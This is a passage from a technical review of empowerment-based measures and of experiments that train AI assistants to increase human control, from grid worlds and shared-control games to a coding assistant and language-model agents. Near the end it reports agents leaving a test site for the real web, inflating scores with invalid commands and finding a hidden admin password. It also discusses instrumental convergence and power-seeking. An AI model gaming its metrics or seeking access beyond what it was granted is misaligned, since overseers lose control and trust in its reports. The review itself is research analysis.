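A less obvious problem is that the random delay favours actions with lasting effects. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose the person presses a button at random at every step and moves to a new room each time. The later state $s^+$ is the state right after the press only one time in ten, so each press carries about 0.02 bits about $s^+$, and the discounted sum is about 0.2. Now suppose the first press locks the person in the chosen room for good. That press carries the full 2 bits and later presses carry nothing, so the sum is 2.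 By this measure, a lift that traps the person is ten times as empowering as one that lets them keep moving. The example is extreme, since people seldom change rooms at random at every step, but it shows that the formula can favour an irreversible choice over a reversible one.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment with two neural networks, without a simulator or a search for the best behaviour. The first network learns to pick out, from a batch of later states, the one that actually followed a given state and the actions that the person and the robot took there. The second learns the same task without the person's action as an input. If the first network does much better, the person's action made a large difference to what followed. The average gap between their scores equals the mutual information plus a constant that does not affect what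 the robot should do.

This takes little enough computation for a system that learns from images, but it needs a record of the person's actions, which may be hard to obtain outside a computer game. The robot also has to learn by trial and error. The formula assumes that the robot and the person observe the same state. A robot that can restrict its own observations might raise its score by doing so instead of by helping the person.

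### Counting reachable states or measuring their spread

An approach that takes less computation is to simulate possible outcomes and measure how varied they are. In a grid world, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. For a lift with reliable buttons, this gives the same 2 bits as capacity, or 1.58 if two buttons lead to the same room.

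Sampling can miss outcomes that are rare under random behaviour. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses simulations to examine how the number of samples affects an empowerment estimate. If a random action sequence reaches some state once in a hundred tries, 100 samples will miss that state 37% of the time, while 1,000 will almost never miss it. A far larger sample could still miss a state that requires a precise series of twenty actions, even if a person trying to reach it would do so easily.

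Counting distinct final states does not work when states are continuous, because almost every simulated run ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues therefore used the variance of the final states, or how far they spread around their average. They tested this substitute on a simulated pendulum, where the true capacity is known, and both measures were highest with the pendulum upright.

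Variance depends on the distance between outcomes as well as their number. If four rooms lie one metre apart along a corridor, the variance of the person's final position is 1.25. Two rooms ten metres apart give a variance of 25, so a robot maximising variance would give up the four rooms for the two. Variance also rises when the world is unpredictable. Du and colleagues assumed that noise is small and equally strong everywhere, so it would not affect which states score highest. A lift that goes to a random room breaks that assumption, and the person's final position varies as much as it would with a working lift.

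*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes three measures that a helper is meant to be able to estimate just by watching the person. *Discrete choice* is the number of states that the person can reach within $n$ steps. It does not account for how likely each state is, and it is impractical to estimate in large or continuous worlds. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the person's state $n$ steps ahead, given how they actually behave. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the person's next action, so estimating it requires only a model of what they will do next.

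When each of a lift's four buttons reliably leads to a different room, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the person's actions and the state they reach. Both are 2 bits for someone who presses every button equally often, and 0.63 bits for someone who presses one button 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly. When outcomes are uncertain, entropic choice is higher than the mutual information because it does not subtract the noise. If the lift ignores its buttons and picks a room at random, entropic choice is still 2 bits, although the mutual information is zero.

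Immediate choice also assumes that every action leads to a different state. If two of the four buttons lead to the same room and the person presses all four equally often, entropic choice falls to 1.5 bits but immediate choice stays at 2.

A helper could also raise the entropy of the whole scene by behaving erratically, without giving the person any more choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measure the entropy that remains once the helper's actions are known. This removes the variety that the helper adds, but not any randomness that comes from the world.

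### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead of information. They represent a goal $g$ as a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's capability for that goal, in state $s$, is

$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C^g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

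This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they were pursuing it, with a discount $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The parameter $\zeta$ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. The other inputs are a world model, a list of possible goals, and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

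Ignoring discounting, a person who can reach any of the four rooms with certainty has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If they reach each one with probability 0.8 and $\zeta = 2$, their power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.64) = 1.36$ bits. The sum inside the logarithm, 2.56, is an effective number of goals, so they have as much power as someone with about two and a half perfectly reliable buttons. A discount of $\gamma_h = 0.9$ for the one-step ride would reduce their power from 1.36 to 1.05 bits.

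Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from axioms. For a single goal, they require that capability depend only on the probabilities of what happens, and that it be zero for an unreachable goal and 1 only for a goal already attained. They also require that capability now depend only on the chances of having more or less capability at the next step, in a consistent and continuous way. A family of formulas meets these conditions. They chose the simplest, the discounted average, and describe the choice as pragmatic.

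The axioms for combining goals narrow the formula further. Power should not depend on how the goals are labeled, and it should rise continuously with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two states should not affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal should change nothing. Together, these axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.

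A further axiom requires that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must grow faster as capability rises. Another requires that delaying all goals equally should not change how states rank. Up to a constant factor, the only terms that satisfy both have the form $C^\zeta$, where $C$ is capability and $\zeta > 1$. Finally, the power of a person who plays two unrelated games should be the sum of their power in each. Combining the games multiplies the number of possible goals, so the function applied to the sum of these terms has to be a logarithm.

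The preference for reliability is the most debatable of these axioms. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defends it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With $\zeta = 2$, the choice between certain outcomes is worth $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, each achievable with probability one half, so that choice is worth $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. Most people would agree that someone choosing between the certain outcomes has more power.

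But the same axiom favours goals that are already easy. With $\zeta = 2$, raising a capability from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the sum, and raising one from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. A robot with time for just one of these improvements would make the first. This is bad for a person whose actual goal is the nearly impossible one, and the robot has no information about which goal the person has.

The axioms require only that $\zeta$ exceed 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Full control over $k$ outcomes gives a person $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If each of the $k$ outcomes happens with probability $1/k$ whatever the person does, power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which equals $-\log_2 k$ when $\zeta = 2$. Symmetry is a reasonable basis for choosing among the permitted values, but it is not evidence about how much people value reliability.

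A measure of power can also count luck as control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* makes this objection to POWER, an older measure that averages the best achievable reward over many possible reward functions. A state that gives a person high reward whatever they do gets a high score, even though the person has no influence. Goal-attainment power has a similar problem when goals overlap. If the lift always goes to the same room, and being there satisfies three of the listed goals, the person has $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of power and no influence. If the goals are mutually exclusive outcomes, someone with no influence cannot score above zero.

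In a small world, a program can compute goal-attainment power by working backwards from the final states, once for each goal. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot learn in two phases. It first learns how the person would pursue each goal, then learns the person's capabilities along with its own policy. The amount of computation grows with the number of goals and the size of the world.

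Heitzig and Potham also give a cheaper version that treats every state as a possible goal and does not need a separate calculation for each one. In a world where no two paths lead to the same state, it is

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma_h^{\zeta}\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\, 2^{I(s')},$$

where $p(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the person gets to $s'$ next if they are trying to. For the lift with buttons that work 80% of the time, again ignoring discounting, this gives $\log_2(1 + 4 \times 0.64) = 1.83$ bits instead of 1.36. The extra 1 stands for the goal of being in the lift, which the person has already attained.

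### Bounded rationality and the best size of a menu

In the lift example, the person always pressed the right button for their goal. People with limited time, attention or knowledge do not always choose the action that serves their goal best. Economists call this *bounded rationality*. It is commonly represented with the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they become more likely to choose the best action. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining the Boltzmann model with a model of habit, so that the person sometimes deliberates and sometimes does what they usually do.

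Suppose a robot can give someone a menu of any size $k$, each option fulfils a different goal, and the option that the person wants has value 1 while the rest have value 0. They pick the right option with probability

$$C = \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, this is 88% for two options and 28% for twenty. Every wrong option takes a small share of the probability, so a longer menu means more mistakes. All $k$ goals have the same capability, which makes the person's power

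$$I(k) = \log_2 k + \zeta\log_2 e^\beta - \zeta\log_2(e^\beta + k - 1).$$

The first term rises as the menu grows, and the last one pulls the total down. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/k = \zeta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, and therefore

$$k = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$ this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Capacity (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
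|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 71% | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 | −1.05 |

Capacity keeps rising as a person gains options, so a robot that maximises it would add options for as long as it could. Goal-attainment power falls after six options, and at a hundred it is lower than with a single option, where capacity is zero bits.

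There is little reason to trust the exact figure for the best number of options. Power changes by less than 0.1 bits between four and ten options, so being slightly off makes little difference. But the best number grows exponentially with $\beta$, from between one and two at $\beta = 1$ to 19 at $\beta = 3$, so a robot that modestly underestimates how well someone chooses could withhold most of the options they could have handled. Whether a best number exists also depends on the reliability axiom. At $\zeta = 1$, power keeps rising with every added option, though by less and less.

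The model also treats the menu as an unsorted list in which a person is equally likely to pick any wrong option. Real menus have headings and search boxes, which let people find one item among thousands. The model would represent a search box as a higher $\beta$. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to vary from one state to another, which gives the robot a reason to make choosing easier as well as to shorten the menu.

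### Where the measures disagree

The table compares the measures on six versions of the lift. Values are in bits and are calculated for a single press, with no discounting, $\zeta = 2$, and four possible goals, one for each room. The person presses the buttons equally often unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Version of the lift | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Log of reachable rooms | Entropic choice | Goal-attainment power |
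|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buttons work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two buttons lead to the same room | 1.58 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| The person presses one button 90% of the time | 2 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Buttons work 80% of the time | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 | 2 | 1.36 |
| The lift picks a room at random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Every button leads to the wrong room | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −∞ |

The last row is a version of a case from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who prove that swapping which outcome goes with which goal leaves mutual information unchanged. In their example, a person has one of two goals, and the interface fails 10% of the time in a way that looks the same for both goals. When the interface matches outcomes to goals correctly, the person attains their goal the other 90% of the time. When the outcomes are swapped, they get the other goal's outcome instead and never attain their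 own. In both cases, an observer can learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the outcome.

The miswired lift scores low in this row because the robot models the person as trusting the labels. After a few rides, most people would work out where the buttons lead and regain their 2 bits of power. Capacity measures what someone who understood the wiring could do, whereas goal-attainment power measures what the robot's model predicts this person would do, so it is only as accurate as that model.

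Failures also affect capacity and goal-attainment power differently. In the fourth row, a failed press takes the person to a wrong room. If it left them stuck between floors instead, capacity would rise from 0.96 to 1.6 bits, because an observer could now tell which presses had failed. The person would still reach the room they want 80% of the time, so their power would stay at 1.36 bits, as long as being stuck is not one of the listed goals.

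To test how much the choice of measure matters in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. They compared capacity with what they call *goal revelation*, the information the outcome gives about the person's goal, and with a lower bound on goal revelation calculated from goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 1$.

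Capacity and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and revelation and the power-based limit did so in 41.8%. Capacity and the power-based limit had an average rank correlation of 0.58 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), which corresponds to ordering about four out of five pairs of states the same way. The conditions favoured agreement because every outcome was a possible goal, no actions were wasted on useless switches, and nothing was miswired.

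## How assistants are trained to raise a person's control, and what tests found

Training an assistant can take millions of steps, and a program has to compute the reward at each one. Computing channel capacity is usually too slow for this, so researchers have trained assistants on faster substitutes. Their tests have progressed from blocks on a grid in 2020 to people writing code in 2025, though programs simulated most of the people in these tests.

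### Random rollouts and shared control

Du and colleagues trained their assistant on the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{original}}$ covers the ordinary requirements of the job, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on the estimated empowerment. The estimate comes from the random simulations, called *rollouts*, described in the previous section.

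In their first test, a simulated person headed straight for a goal on a grid, but heavy blocks stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and could not see the goal. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each one after every move the person made. They ran 100 trials with different goals. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

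| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, by the variance of end states | 100% | 6.71 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

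Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither did anything useful before time ran out. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggested combining the two methods. But with a short and correct list of goals, goal inference got the person to the goal in about half as many steps as maximising empowerment did.

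The simulated person also did not try to signal what they wanted. A real person would probably point at the block, and an assistance game is designed to use such signals.

Du and colleagues then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The player shared the controls with a software copilot, which received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. The copilot overrode an input only if it estimated that another action was better by a set margin. At each state, the program simulated ten random futures and added a bonus for the variance of the craft's final position across those futures.

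With simulated pilots, the bonus helped most when the pilot made random errors. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of episodes when flying alone. Its success rate was 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot trained on the bonus. For a pilot that often repeated its previous action, the two copilots did about equally well (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

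Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot, without being told how the copilots differed. Most people find the game very hard, and the players landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained on the bonus ($p < 0.0001$).

It is less clear that the players had more control. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier, 6.4 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale. They also rated their control over the craft higher, 4.7 to 3.6, but this difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players commented that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters.

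Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the right site, although neither could see where it was. The experiment therefore shows that a control bonus can improve an assistant that already has a task reward, but not that the bonus could replace that reward. The bonus's weight had to stay small (0.001) because at high weights the copilot hovered instead of landing.

### Opening doors and stepping aside

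Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper without a task reward. They rewarded it only for the choice available to another program, the "leader", which had already learned to go for an apple. They measured that choice in the ways described in the previous section.

In one scene, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the closed end of a corridor, which the helper could block. Franzmeyer and colleagues varied how far ahead the helper measured the leader's choice (1, 3 or 12 steps) and how much it weighted the leader's choice in later states (a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7).

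With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper held the door open in the first scene and kept out of the way in the second. With a short horizon and the lower discount factor, it never opened the door. With a short horizon and the higher discount factor, it stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader out, because a dead end would leave the leader few places to go next.

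Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method in both scenes, at every horizon from 1 to 12. The assistant opened the door only at horizons 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both. The experimenters could tell which horizons worked because they knew that the leader wanted the apple. The method is meant for unknown goals, where a designer could not check the horizon this way.

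For larger worlds, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, two players had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper trained on the leader's immediate choice was almost as useful as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The leader was caught less often when the helpers trained on its immediate choice than when they trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, while the reward changes mainly when the leader is caught.

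In another test, which had no map, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom used only two kinds. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted randomly, and 7% to 8% of the time when it maximised their choice. A helper trained on the consumers' own rewards did about as well, at 8%.

Immediate choice works in these games because a leader with several good moves tends to vary which one it takes. But a leader with a clear path to its only goal will take that path nearly every time, which gives it almost no immediate choice. A helper that blocked the path and left the leader alternating between detours could score higher than one that kept the path open.

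The results in foraging and tag also depended on a shortcut. The helper was supposed to learn to help by watching the leader, but in these two games its reward came directly from the leader's policy, which is not available when the leader is a person.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR, which does learn from recorded behaviour. The two networks described in the previous section, one with the person's action as an input and one without, consist of three functions. Each function turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers):

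- $\phi(s, a_R, a_H)$ represents the current state with the robot's and the person's actions.
- $\phi'(s, a_R)$ represents the current state with the robot's action only.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

To train them, the program draws $N$ examples from past play, each pairing a present situation with a later state. Let $x_i$ be the vector for the present in example $i$, and $y_i$ the vector for what followed it. The dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ scores how well present $i$ fits future $j$. Training raises

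$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i \cdot y_j}},$$

which is the log-probability of picking the true future for each present out of all $N$. A second term does the reverse and picks the true present for each future. This is a *contrastive* loss, so called because the functions learn by contrasting true pairs with false ones. The program trains $\phi$ and $\phi'$ separately in this way, both against the same $\psi$.

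The robot's reward is the difference between the two scores:

$$r = \big(\phi(s, a_R, a_H) - \phi'(s, a_R)\big) \cdot \psi(s^+).$$

Apart from a constant, this estimates the logarithm of how much more likely the later state becomes once the person's action is known. Suppose the four-button lift has no power, and the robot can switch it on. With the power on, knowing which button the person pressed raises the probability of the room they reach from one in four to one. That is a factor of four, so the reward is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. With the power off, the button makes no difference and the reward is zero, so the robot learns to switch the power on. Training alternates between collecting play, updating the three functions and updating the robot's policy.

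The first test used Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and the older method reached similar scores, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR scored much higher, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to pass each other ingredients and dishes. The scores below are average rewards, and higher is better.

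| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in every kitchen, beating random play by 21% to 40%. That is the most informative comparison, because reward inference did no better than random play in two of the kitchens and far worse in the third. ESR therefore beat only a weak version of reward inference, and the results are little evidence of how it would compare with a stronger method such as the later *AssistanceZero*.

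The other cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and the people in the grid were also simulated. ESR has therefore not been tested with real people, who might change how they cook once they notice what the assistant is doing.

In one Coordination Ring episode, the assistant behaved the way its designers wanted. The kitchen had two pots, and one was nearly full. The assistant waited until the simulated cook put an onion in the empty pot, then followed the cook's lead by adding an onion to the same pot instead of finishing the other dish.

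In the grid, an assistant that maximized only the person's immediate empowerment did far worse than one that also counted future empowerment, using a discount factor of 0.9.

### Completing code up to a decision

ESR has to learn by working with a person, which is slow and may annoy them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids this by training a coding assistant, called Empower, on finished programs. The idea is that programmers have little influence while typing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and then let them continue.

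To create a training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the text after the cut is, given only the text before it. Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the first $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and $\hat\pi$ the model's probability. The method keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta.$$

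This means that the probability of the whole continuation must be above $2^{-\eta}$. The assistant then trains to produce exactly that continuation and stop.

For example, suppose the cut comes after `for i in`, and the finished program reads:

```python
for i in range(n):
    if row[i] == 'L':
```

With some invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Next piece | Its probability | Probability of the whole continuation | Total in bits |
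|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `(n):` | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| `if` | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| `row[i]` | 0.35 | 0.12 | 3.02 |
| `==` | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.34 |
| `'L':` | 0.30 | 0.03 | 5.08 |

With a threshold of $\eta = 0.32$, the assistant learns to write `range(n):` and stop, which leaves the programmer to decide what happens inside the loop. With $\eta = 4$, it learns to continue to `if row[i] ==`, so the programmer supplies only the value. The experiments used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones. The first threshold requires a continuation to be at least 80% likely, while the second allows one that is only about 6% likely, which is a loose standard for "obvious". The trained assistant has learned from the examples roughly where to stop, and does not calculate these probabilities while it helps someone.

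The method needs no user ratings or records of which suggestions users accepted. In principle, it needs only text that people have written, but in these experiments language models wrote the training text. It consisted of one attempted solution, right or wrong, to each of 4,138 competitive programming questions.

### Simulated and real programmers

The first test paired each assistant with a larger language model that simulated a programmer, on 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggested code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens. The baselines were untrained assistants, with and without a cap on length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table compares Empower with whichever baseline solved the most problems.

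| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Solved with Empower | Solved with best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Empower came first every time. The gain ranged from 10%, which is within the margin of error, to 151%. The 2025 abstract reported an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that is about the size of the largest single gain in the results. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the figure.

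Accepted suggestions were not always helpful ones. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had more of its suggestions accepted than Empower did, yet the pair solved fewer problems. The researchers therefore also used a score that discounts each correct solution by the effort it took:

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}.$$

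A correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer had to read 1,000 tokens and write 200, and an incorrect program scores zero. Empower also scored highest on this measure.

The test did not include simulated programmers working alone, which is a serious gap. The assistants were smaller models than the programmers, so some may have been a hindrance, and Empower may have done best partly because it interfered less.

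In the second test, eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking around a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without the training, capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher could see which was which.

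Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the baseline. The reported $p = 0.015$ matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which is not significantly better than chance ($p = 0.24$). Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the baseline's ($p = 0.0002$). They later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.91 with the baseline ($p = 0.012$), and 17 of the 18 said Empower needed less deleting.

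Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the baseline about 333, so people accepted around 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the baseline. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, at 44 characters compared with 82. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from Empower (22%) than from the baseline (16%).

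The study found that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less at a time. It does not report whether they solved the problem or how quickly, and liking an assistant is weak evidence of being in control. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

### Is stopping at uncertainty the same as empowering?

The argument that Empower increases empowerment starts from effective empowerment with the discount factor set to zero, so that only the person's next token counts. Call that token $A$ and the text that follows $S$. Their mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the token:

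$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S) \le H(A).$$

The method estimates $H(A)$ from the probability of the single token that appears in the program. If a token is almost certain, its entropy and the programmer's influence in typing it are both close to zero. This part of the argument is sound and supports letting the assistant write predictable text.

But the inequality does not guarantee that an *unpredictable* token matters. A programmer might call a variable `count`, `total` or `c`, and the choice is hard to predict but makes no difference to how the program runs. The inequality might be loose here, with the token having high entropy but little influence. Or, if $S$ includes the token itself, the two sides are equal and the name counts as real influence over the future text. Empowerment is then just unpredictability, and choosing a name can score as highly as choosing an algorithm.

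The assistant can also make the opposite error. If most programmers forget to check whether a file exists before overwriting it, leaving out the check is predictable, so the assistant will learn to leave it out for them.

The threshold also doesn't always stop the assistant at a decision. It applies to the whole continuation, so small uncertainties add up. If every token is 98% likely, a threshold of 0.32 cuts the suggestion off after ten tokens, even though the programmer had no decision to make at any of them.

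Training doesn't measure how much control the programmer has after the assistant stops. The assistant therefore isn't trained to give help that becomes useful only later, like fetching a key that a person will need twenty steps later. In ESR's grid, ignoring later empowerment made the assistant much worse.

The method can be described more simply as "stop when unsure". A designer who had never heard of empowerment might use the same rule to avoid wrong guesses, and would expect the same results: fewer suggestions, more of them accepted and less to delete. The experiments do not separate this explanation from the empowerment one. They did not compare Empower with an untrained assistant that stops when its confidence drops, and that comparison would only show whether the training was necessary. To test the empowerment explanation, researchers would need cases where a choice is hard to predict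 but has little influence, such as a variable name, and an assistant that stops only for the choices that matter.

### Language-model agents

A suggested line of code changes nothing until the programmer accepts it, and the programmer can still delete it afterwards. An *agent* built on a language model can itself browse websites, call other software and change settings, often taking many steps between user messages.

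Recent work on empowerment in such agents has mostly measured the agent's control instead of the user's. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a contrastive method like ESR's to estimate how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. Many sentences can describe the same state, so the method first converts the text into vectors that are similar when the meanings are similar. On small text games where the true value could be calculated, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order.

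Researchers estimated agents' empowerment as a way to evaluate them without writing tasks for them. On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no such relationship, and the correlation across all domains together was only 0.39.

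The exceptions show what could go wrong if a designer used such an estimate as a reward. One model scored high on empowerment and low on its tasks because, in 40% of its runs on the Reddit domain, it left the test site and browsed the real web. On customer-service tasks that all the models nearly always failed, the smallest models scored highest on empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. An assistant rewarded for a *user's* empowerment could similarly raise its score by giving the user many ways to get different error messages.

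Song and colleagues also hid the password for a shopping site's administration panel and let an agent look for it. The agent logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, and its estimated empowerment rose sharply when it typed valid credentials. The researchers suggest using this estimate to spot agents that gain more access than intended.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to increase their own empowerment by seeking states from which they could carry out many skills. In the game Crafter, an agent trained this way built a house. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* warns that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeker, so it matters whose actions go into the formula.

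The closest an agent comes to ending a suggestion is handing the decision back to the user, usually by asking a question. Several methods from 2026 train or design agents to do this without using empowerment. *StateAlign* (2026) gives an agent zero reward if it carries out a task before getting information it needs from the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards an assistant for how well it can serve a simulated user after asking questions, including a user who may lose patience at any time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares the expected benefit of asking with that of acting, and counts what the agent would learn if the user corrected its action. The agent learns nothing from an action that ends the interaction, which is a reason to ask first. Empower's stopping rule does not distinguish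 between actions the user can correct and those they cannot.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* proposes extending its method to agents, which would automatically take any action the user would predictably have taken. Suppose each step of a task is 95% predictable. With the threshold from the simulations, the agent would hand control back to the user after four steps, which would make it tiresome to use. With the threshold from the human study, it could take 54 steps in a row, and the chance that the user would have taken all of them is about one in sixteen. A programmer who notices a wrong guess can delete it, but a user may not be able to undo a payment or recall an email. Letting the user accept or reject the finished work does not solve this problem because, as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out, having the final say over whether to use an AI system's output does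 not by itself give a person control over what the system does.

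## Whether more control serves whatever a person values

Several of these assistants helped people without knowing their goals, because control is useful for many purposes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* argues that an assistant that quickly gets people to states where they have many choices will take broadly useful actions, so it does not need to infer anyone's goal.

The *convergence argument* generalises this reasoning. Control helps with nearly every long-term goal, so an AI system can serve a person's long-term goals by increasing their control, without knowing what those goals are. Someone who wants to open a restaurant and someone who wants to sail around the world would both benefit from better health, more money and more free time.

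AI safety researchers usually discuss the underlying idea as a danger. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This tendency is called *instrumental convergence*, and researchers worry that such systems would compete with people for control. The convergence argument applies the same idea to the people an AI system serves.

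### Cannell's version

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, turned the idea into a proposal for building safe AI. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. In realistic environments, the best plans for nearly all long-term goals start the same way, by gaining control.
2. General-purpose AI will therefore benefit from a drive that approximates empowerment.
3. Such an AI will learn a model of the world that includes itself and other agents.
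4. So an altruistic AI can have almost the same design as a selfish one, with other people's empowerment in place of its own.
5. By step 1, raising people's empowerment serves their long-term values, whatever those are.

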